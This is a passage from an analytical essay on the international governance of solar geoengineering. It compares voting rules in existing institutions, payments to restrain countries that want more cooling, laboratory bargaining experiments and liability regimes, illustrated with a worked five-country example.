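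Members had that veto in mind when they raised the threshold for charter amendments from 80% to 85% of the votes in the 1970s, as the American share fell towards 20%. The United States later held up a package of reforms agreed in 2010 until Congress approved them in December 2015, although members with more than three quarters of the votes had already accepted them.

Smaller members of the IMF can be outvoted. In 2006 governors holding about 90% of the votes raised the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey over the objections of India, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. The objectors lost only a little relative voting weight, because no majority can change a member's quota without its consent. A member can also leave at once by written notice, as Cuba did in 1964. Most governments stay because membership gives them the right to borrow in a crisis, which is worth a lot to a country that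 may need it and much less to the United States.

Weighted votes would reduce the mismatch between votes and power in Weitzman's assembly, where the United States would have about 4% of the votes. The IMF weights votes by economic size, and the satellite organisation Intelsat weighted them by use of its network. But a threshold as high as 85% protects whatever level of cooling is already in place. Suppose the five countries, A to E, each have a fifth of the votes and any change needs 85%, so all five must agree. Starting from no cooling, they would agree on about 0.2 °C, and A would then block anything higher. If E had already set 1.5 °C, E alone could block every decrease. Under the two-thirds rule of the ozone treaty, the other four could lower the level to 0.4 °C, but only if someone proposed that level directly. If they went in small steps, they would get stuck at 0.8 °C, because D would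 be satisfied there and stop voting for further cuts.

### Who could vote on cooling today?

The UN Security Council already has more formal power than Weitzman's assembly would. Nine of its 15 members can bind every state in the UN once they find a threat to peace. But any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. The Council might therefore restrain India or Brazil, but it could not restrain the United States or China, the two states that Horton and colleagues think could deploy against strong opposition.

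The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has the longest record on geoengineering. Its parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so in effect they decide by consensus. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) describes how the president of their October 2026 meeting in Yerevan offered compromise texts on the last disputed points and adopted them once nobody objected. Reaching consensus meant dropping passages on harmful subsidies. Consensus can also fail for mundane reasons. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the previous conference ran so late that it lost its quorum and had to resume months later.

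In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted a text against any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is adequate science and a global system of control, with an exception for small research studies. As quoted in the CBD's *Climate Change and Biodiversity*, the decision only "invites" governments to "consider the guidance". That is weaker than the names used by campaigners, who treat it as a ban. The ETC Group, which opposes geoengineering, called it a "landmark moratorium" in *UN Convention still says "No" to manipulating the climate* (2016) and reported that the parties had reaffirmed it that year. The HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition with similar aims, uses the more cautious term "de facto moratorium". The United States has never ratified the convention, so even a binding version would not cover one of the two states that matter most.

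The parties adopted nearly 50 decisions in Yerevan. The CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists scientific topics including protected areas, invasive species and synthetic biology, but not geoengineering.

The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, came closer to binding law. In 2013 its parties adopted an amendment that would forbid listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless a government issues a permit. The only kind listed so far is fertilising the ocean to make plankton absorb carbon, and only research could get a permit for it. The amendment takes effect when two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and then binds only those that have. A decade after its adoption, about half a dozen of the more than fifty parties had accepted it. Even in force, it would not cover particles in the stratosphere, and the United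 States is not a party to this treaty either.

The UN Environment Assembly includes all 193 UN members. Its rules allow a simple majority vote, but delegates nearly always look for consensus, and its resolutions are not binding. In 2019 Switzerland proposed an assessment of geoengineering technologies, but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024 Switzerland asked for a group of experts to report on solar geoengineering, but African countries wanted a commitment against its use instead. In *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, Aarti Gupta, a political scientist who co-founded a campaign for such a commitment, lists Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu as supporters of the African position. Other states would not accept the commitment, and Switzerland withdrew its draft again.

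*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that nobody tabled a resolution on the subject at the next session, in December 2025. (SRM, or solar radiation modification, is another name for solar geoengineering.) The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* shows that the assembly could agree on little even on less divisive topics. For example, a resolution on minerals and metals passed only after its text stated that it would not open a new track of negotiations. The assembly cannot pass a resolution on solar geoengineering before it next meets, in December 2027.

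The UN climate convention also works by consensus, which makes it poorly suited to such a vote. Its November 2026 conference in Antalya closed without adopting its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). Governments that cannot agree on a text about emissions after three decades of negotiating are unlikely to agree on a global temperature there.

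### A rule that no majority could approve deployment

Some academics and governments want to rule out solar geoengineering. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that grew out of a January 2022 academic article, asks governments to promise no public funding for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support for it in international institutions. African environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism in 2023 and reaffirmed their opposition in July 2025. Gupta counts close to sixty countries, all in the Global South, that now favour a non-use agreement or something similar.

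The campaign mainly argues that existing international institutions cannot govern planetary cooling fairly or effectively. On this view, an assembly that votes on the right amount, as Weitzman proposes, is unrealistic, and working on the technology only brings ungoverned deployment closer. The record of the UN bodies gives this argument some support.

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Gupta and colleagues make a second, legal argument in a 2026 article, which the University of Amsterdam summarises. They argue that precaution in international law normally stops an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They think nobody could gather that evidence safely, because only a test large enough to endanger people would reveal what full deployment does to rainfall and ecosystems. They criticise a May 2026 UNEP working paper, which found the technology not currently viable as a response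 to climate change but presented continued research under global oversight as prudent.

Hassan and Thompson, who work for a group that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, reply that an agreement not to use the technology must not keep people from learning about it. Civil society and youth groups they met in Nairobi worried that closing the discussion would let more powerful actors decide out of sight. Many of those groups also wanted firm limits on unilateral experiments, so the disagreement is partly about research, not only use. Ignorance might make a treaty easier to sign, as with Weitzman's veil, but it would also leave poorer countries less able to judge a programme someone else starts.

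In the five-country example, a ban on use is stricter than unanimity, since all five countries would vote for 0.2 °C of cooling. A ban that everyone obeyed would still remove about 88% of the avoidable loss. But if too little cooling were three times as bad as too much, the ban would be much worse than free driving, with a summed loss of 2.625 compared with 1.0.

The larger weakness is that the states able to deploy against strong opposition have little reason to sign. E loses 0.375 under a ban but only 0.275 under the vote, so it has even less reason to join a ban. None of the countries that Gupta names could deploy against strong opposition. A widely shared norm might still make acting alone politically harder, which is probably the most the campaign can hope for from the United States or China.

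The same countries (those of Africa, plus Pakistan, Mexico, Colombia and the two Pacific islands) have about 2.03 billion people, between 24 and 25% of the world's population. In Weitzman's assembly they would fall just short of the quarter that can force a decrease, and one more medium-sized country would take them past it. Opponents of deployment might therefore do better in such an assembly than they expect, at least if governments vote as their ministers have spoken.

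### When states accept being outvoted

The obvious explanation for the three precedents is that governments tolerate majority votes when leaving would do them serious harm or when little is at stake. We cannot tell from three cases which condition matters, because the ozone treaty and most EU law meet both. The 2015 asylum vote, an exception, is more informative because it met only the first. Leaving the EU would have been very harmful, but the stakes were high, and two of the four outvoted governments, Hungary and the Czech Republic, stayed in and disobeyed. An agreement that is very harmful to leave can apparently pass the joining test without passing the compliance test.

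The IMF's history suggests that great powers may also require a veto over the biggest decisions. The United States has held one for eighty years and has remained a member, even though some of the stakes are large and it would lose less by leaving than a country that may need a loan. None of these cases shows a superpower accepting a binding vote that it could lose on a matter it considers vital.

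Solar geoengineering is a harder case on every count. A free driver outside the assembly would get exactly the cooling it wants, and would care a great deal about the result. To induce it to join, members could copy the ozone treaty and restrict trade with states that stay out. In the example, the restrictions would have to leave E worse off by more than 0.275 for as long as the treaty lasts. The ozone treaty's restrictions covered a few chemicals and cost its members little, whereas broad sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries imposing them. Offering E a veto, as the IMF does for the United States, would not restrain it if it had already begun to cool. If cooling had not yet begun, E could use the veto to block other countries' motions but not to get the extra cooling it wants, so it would still do better outside.

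## Paying the most eager countries to hold back

If a free driver does better outside a treaty than inside it, the other countries could pay it to come in. Countries that would otherwise get too much cooling would give the keenest country money, or some other benefit, for as long as it cooled less than it wanted to. (Compensating countries that the cooling harms is a separate proposal, in which the money flows the other way.)

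Governments have struck bargains like this before. In the early twentieth century, Japanese and Canadian hunters were killing North Pacific fur seals at sea so fast that the herds on American and Russian islands were collapsing. Under a 1911 treaty, Japan and Canada stopped hunting at sea, and in return the United States and Russia each gave them a combined 30% of the skins taken on land. The treaty lasted about three decades, until Japan withdrew. It had only four parties, and because the skins were shared every year, a country that resumed hunting at sea stood to lose its share.

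### The price of restraint

E would lose 0.275 by accepting the efficient level of 0.4 °C instead of its own 1.5 °C, so the others must pay it at least that much. But paying only E is not enough, because once E holds back, D can save 0.1 by adding cooling until it reaches its own ideal level of 0.8 °C. If the others pay D as well, C can still save 0.05 by raising cooling to 0.6 °C.

| Country | Gain from 0.4 °C instead of 1.5 °C | Payment needed to leave cooling at 0.4 °C |
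|---|---|---|
| A | 0.825 | none |
| B | 0.825 | none |
| C | 0.625 | 0.050 |
| D | 0.425 | 0.100 |
| E | −0.275 | 0.275 |

The bill comes to 0.425. A and B together gain 1.65, nearly four times as much.

It seems odd to pay C and D, since they benefit a great deal from E's restraint. They can demand money only if E will hold back whatever they do. The payers could change this by tying E's payment to the global level of cooling instead of to E's own spraying. If D then added cooling, E would lose its payment and return to 1.5 °C, where D loses 0.525 instead of 0.1. C and D would therefore not add cooling even if they were unpaid, and the bill would fall to 0.275. But E's income would depend on what its neighbours did, so E would probably ask for more.

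Even at 0.425, either A or B could pay the whole bill and still gain 0.4, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Suppose they decide separately whether to offer to pay, and split the bill if both do. In one equilibrium A always pays, and in another B always pays, but nothing determines which they will reach. In a third, each offers with a probability of about 65%. About 12% of the time, neither offers and the world gets 1.5 °C, even though either country could have afforded to prevent it.

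### A proof that the payers can afford it

Bakalova and Belaia (2023), in *Stability of Efficient International Agreements on Solar Geoengineering*, prove that the payers can cover the bill in a broad class of cases. Like Weitzman, they treat the cooling itself as free, but they square the distance from the ideal level:

D = (α/2)(G − k)²

G is the actual level of cooling, k is the country's ideal level, and α sets how steeply the loss rises and is the same for every country.

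In their game, countries first decide whether to join a coalition, members then pay into a fund, and finally every country chooses how much to cool. The coalition picks the average of its members' ideal cooling levels. Bakalova and Belaia call the members who want more than this average free drivers, and the other members non-drivers. If the fund is too small to satisfy every free driver, contributors get their money back and the agreement collapses. Non-drivers therefore risk nothing by contributing. If their contributions add up to exactly the required sum, none of them can gain by giving less, because the deal would fail.

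Bakalova and Belaia prove that the most the non-drivers would pay is never less than the minimum the drivers would accept in total. The non-drivers would pay up to the amount they save by avoiding the free driver's level of geoengineering. Each driver would accept no less than what it would gain by leaving the agreement while everyone else stayed.

In the five-country example, where the average is 0.7 °C, D would need 0.01 and E 0.64 to hold back, a total of 0.65. A, B and C would be willing to pay 1.44, 1.12 and 0.80, a total of 3.36. Any fund between 0.65 and 3.36 leaves both sides at least as well off as before, and its size depends on who bargains harder.

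The proof is short. Leave out the factor α/2, which is common to all countries, and write h for the highest ideal level. A non-driver with ideal level k gains

(h − k)² − (G − k)² = (h − G)[(h − k) + (G − k)]

Since h is at least as high as G, this is at least 2(h − G)(G − k). Because G is an average, the non-drivers' distances below it add up to the same total as the drivers' distances above it. The non-drivers' combined gain is therefore at least 2(h − G) times the drivers' total distance above G. Each driver asks only for the square of its own distance, which cannot exceed (h − G) times that distance. The non-drivers therefore gain at least twice what the drivers ask for, which is more than the proposition requires.

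*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains that economists call an agreement internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining. If the payers know what each driver wants and actually contribute, the fund makes the agreement internally stable, so the scheme passes the joining test.

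The guarantee also depends on aiming for the average. Country A could not buy its own ideal level of 0.2 °C, because the other four would want 2.25 in compensation to stay there and A would gain only 1.69. In an extension where some countries count for more than others, Bakalova and Belaia show that the drivers' claims remain affordable if each country's gains and losses are weighted the same as its voice in the decision. But a driver with little weight still wants its full payment in cash. If all the weight were on A, the coalition would choose 0.2 °C and the weighted proof would still hold, but A's gain would not cover the payments.

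### Who would pay whom

To see who might pay, Bakalova and Belaia took estimates by Rickels and colleagues of how geoengineering would change each country's economic output. They kept the 19 economies with the most to gain or lose, counting the European Union as one, and weighted them by an index of national power. The best level of geoengineering for the group was 3.37 watts per square metre, somewhat less than the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Venezuela, the free driver, wanted 8.39 watts per square metre.

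Besides Venezuela, the countries that wanted more than the group's level were Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Congo, Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt and India. The United States, China and Japan wanted less, and Russia, Canada and the United Kingdom wanted none. The money would therefore flow mostly from richer countries to poorer ones. Bakalova and Belaia would use tariffs or sanctions, rather than payments, to restrain rich countries such as Saudi Arabia, which can afford to adapt to the heat.

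The model's formula implies that Venezuela alone would need about 19 billion dollars, but Bakalova and Belaia describe the sums as illustrative. They gave every country the same damage curve, whatever the size of its economy, and think this understates what rich countries would pay and overstates what poor ones would need.

A more serious problem is that every country in the model can deploy. Horton and colleagues consider the United States and China the only states able to go ahead against strong opposition, and in this calibration both want less cooling than is best for the group. If only those two could deploy, the world would get too little cooling, and there would be no free driver to pay.

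That conclusion rests on one set of projections for the middle of the century, and a great power's wishes could change after a few deadly summers. Vulnerable states might also find a partner able to help them deploy. In *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance*, Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan imagine a future in which vulnerable states do deploy, and compare how a bloc of great powers might respond. Such a bloc could pay those states to hold back, which would be fairly cheap if they are poor.

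### What would change the price

Cutting emissions makes the bargain cheaper. In the model, emission cuts reduce every country's ideal level in the same proportion, and the minimum fund varies with the square of those levels. If cuts halve all the ideal levels, the fund needs only a quarter as much money. If the levels double because greenhouse gases keep building up, it needs four times as much. A payer that commits to decades of payments will therefore owe more over time if it neglects its emissions.

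When too much cooling does more harm than too little, as Weitzman assumed, the efficient level of cooling falls. The free drivers then have to give up more cooling and ask for more compensation, but the amount other countries are willing to pay rises faster, so there is more room for a deal. If the harm from excess is extreme, the efficient level approaches the lowest ideal level of any country, which is zero in the 19-economy calibration because some countries want no cooling.

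Cooling might also do a fixed amount of harm to every country as soon as any country starts it, for example by setting off international conflict. Suppose this harm adds 1.0 to each of the five countries' squared losses. No cooling is then best for the group, but E would still deploy, because reaching 1.5 °C reduces its squared loss by 2.25. After subtracting the fixed harm, E would need 1.25 to abstain. The other four would gain 7.0 from its restraint, so they could afford to pay E for a complete moratorium. Paying E is more promising than asking it to join a ban without compensation, as the campaign for a non-use agreement does.

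Payments may be unnecessary if deployment is expensive, because an eager country would then want to stay in the coalition to share the cost. In the calibration, only Mexico and Pakistan still gained by leaving once costs were high enough. But current cost estimates are so low that cost sharing looks unlikely to keep eager countries in. The threat of counter-geoengineering can also keep countries in an agreement, as in Ansink and Weikard's model.

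### The bargain in a laboratory

All of this shows that enough money exists, but not that anyone would hand it over. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested whether people would pay in an experiment with 264 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, and teammates could chat and had to agree on every decision. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Teams chose how many units to "produce", and the group's total represented the global level of cooling.

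In each round, a team received 150 tokens. It paid 4 tokens for every unit it produced and lost 10 for every unit by which the group's total missed its ideal level, in either direction. The ideal levels were 2, 6 and 10, and everyone knew them. Teams played five rounds in pairs without payments, then five in pairs under the rules of their own treatment, and finally fifteen in groups of six, with two teams at each ideal level. There were three treatments:

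- **No payments** (72 students).
- **Free offers** (72 students). Any team could promise any other team up to 150 tokens for producing more than, less than or exactly a stated amount.
- **Structured offers** (120 students). The teams with the highest ideal level could only receive offers. The others had to offer either 34 or 70 tokens and request a total of either 2 or 6 units. In groups of six, both of the keenest teams had to comply, each producing half of the total, and they shared the money equally.

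Offers were binding: if a team did what an offer asked, it received the tokens automatically.

In a pair, the efficient total is the lower of the two teams' ideal levels, because production costs money. If those levels are 2 and 10 and no payment is made, the keener team produces 10 units and earns 110 tokens. Producing only 2 would leave it with 62, so it needs at least 48 tokens to hold back. The other team gains 80 tokens from the reduction, so any payment between 48 and 80 tokens leaves both better off.

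In a group of six, the efficient total is 6, and reaching it takes more coordination. Moving from 10 to 6 units is worth 40 tokens to each of the four less eager teams, while the two most eager teams need 64 tokens in total as compensation. No team will pay that much alone, so at least two have to contribute, and a team that expects no other offers has no reason to make one. The five-country example needs less coordination because either A or B could pay alone.

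| | No payments | Free offers | Structured offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total in pairs (efficient: 3.3) | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Average total in groups of six (efficient: 6) | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Combined earnings in groups of six (efficient: 716) | 586 | 605 | 633 |
| Rounds with a payment, pairs | – | 29% | 48% |
| Rounds with a payment, groups of six | – | 68% | 28% |

Free offers made no statistically detectable difference to the total in either setting, but structured offers reduced it. In groups of six, structured offers raised combined earnings by 8%, only about a third of the possible improvement, and 10 was still the most common total.

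### Why the offers failed

In groups of six, teams made at least one offer in 97% of rounds with free offers and 87% of rounds with structured ones. The main problem was the quality of the offers. Ghidoni and colleagues examined the pairs, where good offers are easiest to tell from bad ones. Of the free offers made to the keener team, 88% would have benefited the sender but only 28% would have benefited the receiver, so in most cases the sender had offered too little for what it asked.

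Keen teams also accepted only 6 of the 14 free offers that would have benefited both sides, compared with 62 of 77 structured ones. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that the teams that refused may have come to feel entitled to their ideal level and wanted more than their actual loss to give it up, although the experiment could not test this.

In groups of six, free offers led to payments in most rounds, but the payments achieved little because the senders did not coordinate. When the two most eager teams received two or more offers between them, all the offers went to one team 36% of the time. The other team could then make up for whatever the first had cut.

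Confusion does not seem to explain the failure. The median team made no mistakes in a quiz on the rules, and few chat messages expressed confusion. About a third of the messages teams sent while deciding on offers were about how useless offers were. Pairs with ideal levels of 2 and 10 had the most to gain, but they were no more likely to find a good deal.

Unlike free offers, structured offers came from a short menu and, in groups of six, treated the keenest teams as a bloc. In pairs, structured offers lowered the total by 1.7 units more than free offers did, and only the menu can explain this because pairs have no blocs. In groups of six the gap was 1.3 units, but it should have been larger than in pairs if blocs had added much. The comparison covers only 16 groups of six, though, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from blocs.

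The menu probably worked because it ruled out most bad offers. The experimenters chose both prices and both targets, knowing every team's ideal level, and made sure that an efficient deal was available. In a real negotiation, someone would have to choose the menu without that knowledge. A treaty secretariat or an expert panel might try, but governments would fight over which prices and targets to include before they negotiated any offers.

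Governments might do better or worse than the students. They would have more at stake, and years to talk. The teams could communicate only through their offers, and Ghidoni and colleagues note that bargaining experiments usually reach efficient results when people can talk freely. The limit on communication may be the main reason for the failure. But the students also had advantages that governments would lack. All ideal levels and offers were public, offers were binding, and at most six parties had to agree. I expect talking would fix many of the badly priced offers, but it would not by itself settle who pays.

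### What the Coase theorem leaves out

These results challenge the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, which holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right at the start. FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists several versions of the theorem. In Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen's version, efficiency depends on whether the parties can settle their disagreements by cooperating.

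Suppose the five countries have their original losses and each has the right to cool as much as it likes. A and B then pay 0.425, and the world cools by 0.4 °C. If instead nobody may cool beyond the level that all five accept, cooling starts at 0.2 °C, A's ideal level. Moving to 0.4 °C makes A worse off by 0.15, but each of the other four gains 0.05, so together they can pay A to agree. Beyond 0.4 °C, A and B would lose more than the other three would gain, so the bargaining stops at the same level as under the first rule.

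The distribution of losses depends heavily on who holds the right. If E has the right to cool, the payment E receives covers its whole loss, and A ends up worse off. If A has the right to refuse, A loses nothing, while E bears a loss of 0.275 and also helps to pay A. The theorem does not determine who should hold the right, which is likely to be what governments argue about most. Because no court can enforce a right to refuse, any country able to cool would in practice have the right to do so.

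The theorem also assumes that everyone affected takes part in the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that when bargaining is voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then negotiate. In their model of a public good, even very small bargaining costs can prevent an efficient outcome. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that bargaining is efficient between two parties but can fail among more than two if participation is voluntary. A and B face this problem when each waits for the other to pay.

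Bargains of this kind also happen outside the laboratory. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) review environmental cases in which either the polluter or the victim paid, and most of the substantial ones involved more than two parties. They could not tell whether the deals were the best available or only better than no deal. For solar geoengineering, a deal that was only better than none would still be worth having. In the five-country example, lowering the level from 1.5 to 0.8 °C would remove most of the avoidable loss.

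### Does payment reward threats?

Paying a country not to do something makes it profitable to threaten to do it. A government might exaggerate how much cooling it needs, or threaten a programme it never meant to carry out.

A fund like the one Bakalova and Belaia describe fails the honesty test. Exaggeration is especially profitable because a country's stated ideal level affects both the target and the payment. With squared losses, an honest E receives at least 0.64, which just covers its loss at 0.7 °C. If E claims to want 2.5 °C instead of 1.5, the average rises to 0.9 °C and E's apparent loss rises to 2.56. Its true loss is only 0.36, so a payment that covers the apparent loss leaves E 2.2 ahead. The other four would still gain by paying, even if they suspected the truth, because keeping the level at 0.9 °C instead of 1.5 is worth a combined 3.36 to them.

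One answer is to offer a fixed price and refuse to negotiate. Suppose the losses are the original ones, and A and B offer E 0.5 a year to accept 0.4 °C, whatever E says about its needs. E gains nothing by lying once the offer is fixed, and it accepts if its true ideal level is 2.4 °C or lower. But A and B pay nearly twice what E needs. They also have to base the price on outside evidence, such as heat deaths and crop losses, or E will exaggerate before they set it.

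Empty threats are harder to deal with. If the fund pays any country that says it wants more cooling, far too many will apply. If it pays only countries that are able to deploy, governments have a reason to build aircraft to qualify, and some may later use them. Every other government would also learn from the first payment that threats work.

Paying countries in kind would reduce the temptation to bluff about how much heat harms them. Bakalova and Belaia suggest thinking of their fund as an adaptation fund, which would reduce heat damage in the recipient countries. Irrigation, cooling centres and sea walls are worth much more to a country that is really suffering than to one that is bluffing. Unlike cash, these projects may also reduce how much cooling the country wants, giving it less reason to break the deal later.

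It is also unfair to call every such payment a ransom. Most of the recipients in the calibration are hot, fairly poor countries, and several have contributed little to global warming. Holding back would leave them hotter so that Canada or Russia could avoid unwanted cooling, and a payment that covers this harm looks more like compensation than extortion. "Ransom" fits better when a country asks for more than its loss.

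Finus and Furini (2022) identify conditions under which the threat to deploy geoengineering can hold together a large agreement to cut emissions, because its members want to keep outsiders from deploying. But McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues find in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* that countries acting separately may cut emissions either more or less when a free driver threatens to act.

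A powerful country might prefer threatening sanctions to paying. *A Unifying Theory of Foreign Intervention in Domestic Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz and Harding, 2022) models a dominant state that wants to change a weaker state's climate policy. If the weaker state already gains from an agreement, the dominant state pays nothing and takes the gains for itself. If the weaker state needs persuading, the dominant state prefers sanctions as long as threatening them costs it nothing, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. When sanctions are moderately costly, it pays if the required sum is small and threatens sanctions if the sum is large. This would limit how much a weak state could extort, because a high enough demand would bring sanctions instead of money.

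The model is less reassuring when the free driver is the dominant state. If the United States or China wanted the most cooling, sanctions would be hard to use, and smaller and often poorer countries would have to pay a superpower to hold back. The payments would have to be large enough to matter to an economy of that size. Bakalova and Belaia also warn that money may not be enough for a government with wider geopolitical aims, a concern that applies more to a superpower than to Bangladesh.

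## Liability and compensation funds for harmed regions

A liability rule would require the free driver to pay the countries it harms. The rule is meant both to compensate victims for losses such as failed harvests or flooded towns and to deter excessive cooling, since a government that expects to pay for harm will probably cool less. These aims can conflict, because a rule that deters well may leave some victims with nothing.

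Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only that the cooling caused its loss. Under fault-based liability, it must also prove that the deployer was careless or broke a rule. A no-fault fund pays victims from money its members have already paid in, so nobody has to prove who was at fault.

### The legal starting point

The best-known case on cross-border pollution concerns sulfur dioxide, the gas that many proposals would put into the stratosphere. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no country may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid about $428,000 in all.

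*Liability for Solar Geoengineering* (Horton, Parker and Keith, 2015), the main survey of later precedents, distinguishes state responsibility from state liability. State responsibility arises when a government breaks an obligation, such as the duty to take proper care to prevent harm abroad. State liability requires a government to pay for harm from a lawful activity, however careful it was.

Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, mostly holds states responsible for breaching their obligations. In *International Compensation and Liability* (2019), the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds finds a possible basis for claims when solar geoengineering breaks international law. A deployer that had studied the risks and consulted its neighbours might therefore owe nothing for a failed monsoon. In *State Responsibility for Environmental Harm from Climate Engineering* (2015), Reichwein,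 Hubert and colleagues applied the customary rules to stratospheric particles and found them useful mainly for understanding the limits of existing law.

The International Court of Justice strengthened these rules somewhat in a July 2025 advisory opinion on greenhouse gases. It held that a state may owe reparation to the states it injures if it breaches its duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The opinion is not binding, and an injured state would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss.

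Horton and colleagues think a deployer would be very unlikely to escape liability by arguing that it was preventing worse harm from global warming, and they found no precedent for such a defence.

### A fallen satellite and 147 oil spills

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is the only treaty in the survey that rests entirely on state liability. A state that launches an object into space is strictly liable, without limit, for damage the object does on the ground. Only governments can bring claims. If talks fail, a three-person commission decides the claim, but its award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

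Horton and colleagues found one claim under the Space Liability Convention. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, claimed 6 million and accepted 3 million in 1981. The settlement was a modest success for two Cold War opponents, but Canada recovered less than a quarter of its costs even though nobody disputed whose satellite it was.

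Oil spills have led to much larger payments. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* polluted British and French coasts in 1967, governments set up a layered compensation system. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. Above that limit, international funds pay the rest, using levies on companies that import oil. Governments raised the limits several times after expensive spills, and countries that join the top layer can now receive about $1.3 billion (in 2014 prices) for a single spill. By 2013 the funds had paid £569 million for 147 spills, mostly without going to court. There is some evidence that the system also encouraged safer shipping.

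Harm from solar geoengineering could be expensive. Horton and colleagues assumed that a badly affected country might lose about 1% of its national income, or roughly $10 billion for Indonesia and $100 billion for China. They took the 1% from an estimate of damage from climate change, so these figures are only rough.

Ports can enforce the oil system by turning away uninsured tankers, but this would not work against a free driver, because a country that sprays particles from its own airfields does not need access to foreign ports. Governments also cannot easily sue one another in ordinary courts, where states are generally immune.

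Governments have often negotiated liability treaties and then failed to ratify them. Five of the sixteen agreements that Horton and colleagues listed were not in force at the time, including those on hazardous waste and on environmental emergencies in Antarctica. At least one has since taken effect, but the record suggests that governments are more willing to support liability in principle than to accept it when they may have to pay.

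### Why full liability gives too little cooling

Solar geoengineering helps most countries in small amounts and harms them in large ones, whereas any amount of spilled oil is harmful. A liability rule therefore affects the deployer's choice differently than it would if every amount of geoengineering were harmful.

If E alone deploys in the original five-country example and must pay for all overcooling, measured from each country's ideal level, it stops at 0.2 °C of cooling. Up to that point no country is overcooled, so E owes nothing and saves 0.25 per degree. Beyond it, A is overcooled and E owes A 0.75 per degree, three times what E saves.

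Continuing to the efficient level of 0.4 °C would also benefit B, C and D. But E has to compensate A for its loss and gets nothing for the gains it brings to others, so it stops too early.

A court could instead compare each country with a world without deployment. A loses 0.05 if there is no cooling, and it loses the same amount again when

0.75(y − 0.2) = 0.05, or y ≈ 0.27 °C

Below that level, A is better off than with no cooling, so it has no claim. E therefore continues cooling to about 0.27 °C, which is closer to the efficient level but still too low.

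*A Model of Solar Radiation Management Liability* (Pfrommer, 2018) combines these two measures of harm with strict liability and three kinds of fault-based rule. Only one combination always produces the efficient level of cooling. Under it, the court measures harm from each country's ideal level but makes the deployer pay only if cooling exceeds a limit, which is set by weighing every country's gains and losses. In the example, the limit would be 0.4 °C. E would cool by exactly that much, because it would owe nothing at the limit and stopping earlier would only increase its own loss.

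| Rule | Cooling E chooses (°C) | Summed loss | E's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 1.5 | 3.000 | 0 |
| Strict, measured from ideal levels | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| Strict, measured from no deployment | 0.27 | 0.608 | 0.308 |
| Fault-based, with a limit of 0.4 °C | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.275 |

Nobody pays compensation in any of these cases. Strict liability deters E from causing harm, so there is nothing to compensate. Under the fault-based rule, A is 0.15 worse off than at its ideal level but receives nothing, because E is not at fault. Victims would receive money mainly when the cooling had worse effects than the deployer had expected, which could easily happen with rainfall.

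Pfrommer doubts that an international court would adopt the efficient rule, because courts generally cannot consider effects on countries outside the case. If A sued E, the judges would leave out B, C and D, weigh A's loss of 0.75 per degree against E's gain of 0.25, and set the limit at 0.2 °C.

Another way to correct strict liability would be to charge E for only a share of the harm. If E pays a share s, measured from ideal levels, it owes 0.75s per degree between 0.2 and 0.4 °C. It keeps cooling if this is less than 0.25, so if s is below one third. Past 0.4 °C both A and B have claims, so E owes 1.5s per degree and stops if s is above one sixth. Any share between one sixth and one third gives exactly 0.4 °C. But no court could know these limits in advance, because they depend on every country's ideal level and on how much harm each degree does. If the court set the share below one twelfth,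 E would go to 1.5 °C. If harm is measured from a world without deployment, no share gives 0.4 °C, because E's choice jumps from 0.27 to 0.53 °C as its share falls below one third.

These errors have little effect in the example, where even the strictest rule removes about 98% of the avoidable loss. Pfrommer got similar results for 22 regions of the world, using the average of thirteen climate models and assuming that each region wants its pre-industrial climate back. When the regions cared about rainfall, free driving caused more than six times as much damage as climate change without cooling. Strict liability measured from ideal levels reduced this to 5.8% of the damage from climate change alone, close to the lowest possible level of 5.1%.

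When the regions cared only about temperature, liability for harm measured against a world without deployment had no effect. Even the cooling chosen by the free driver left every region closer to its old temperature than no cooling would have, so no region had a claim. But free driving did little damage in that case.

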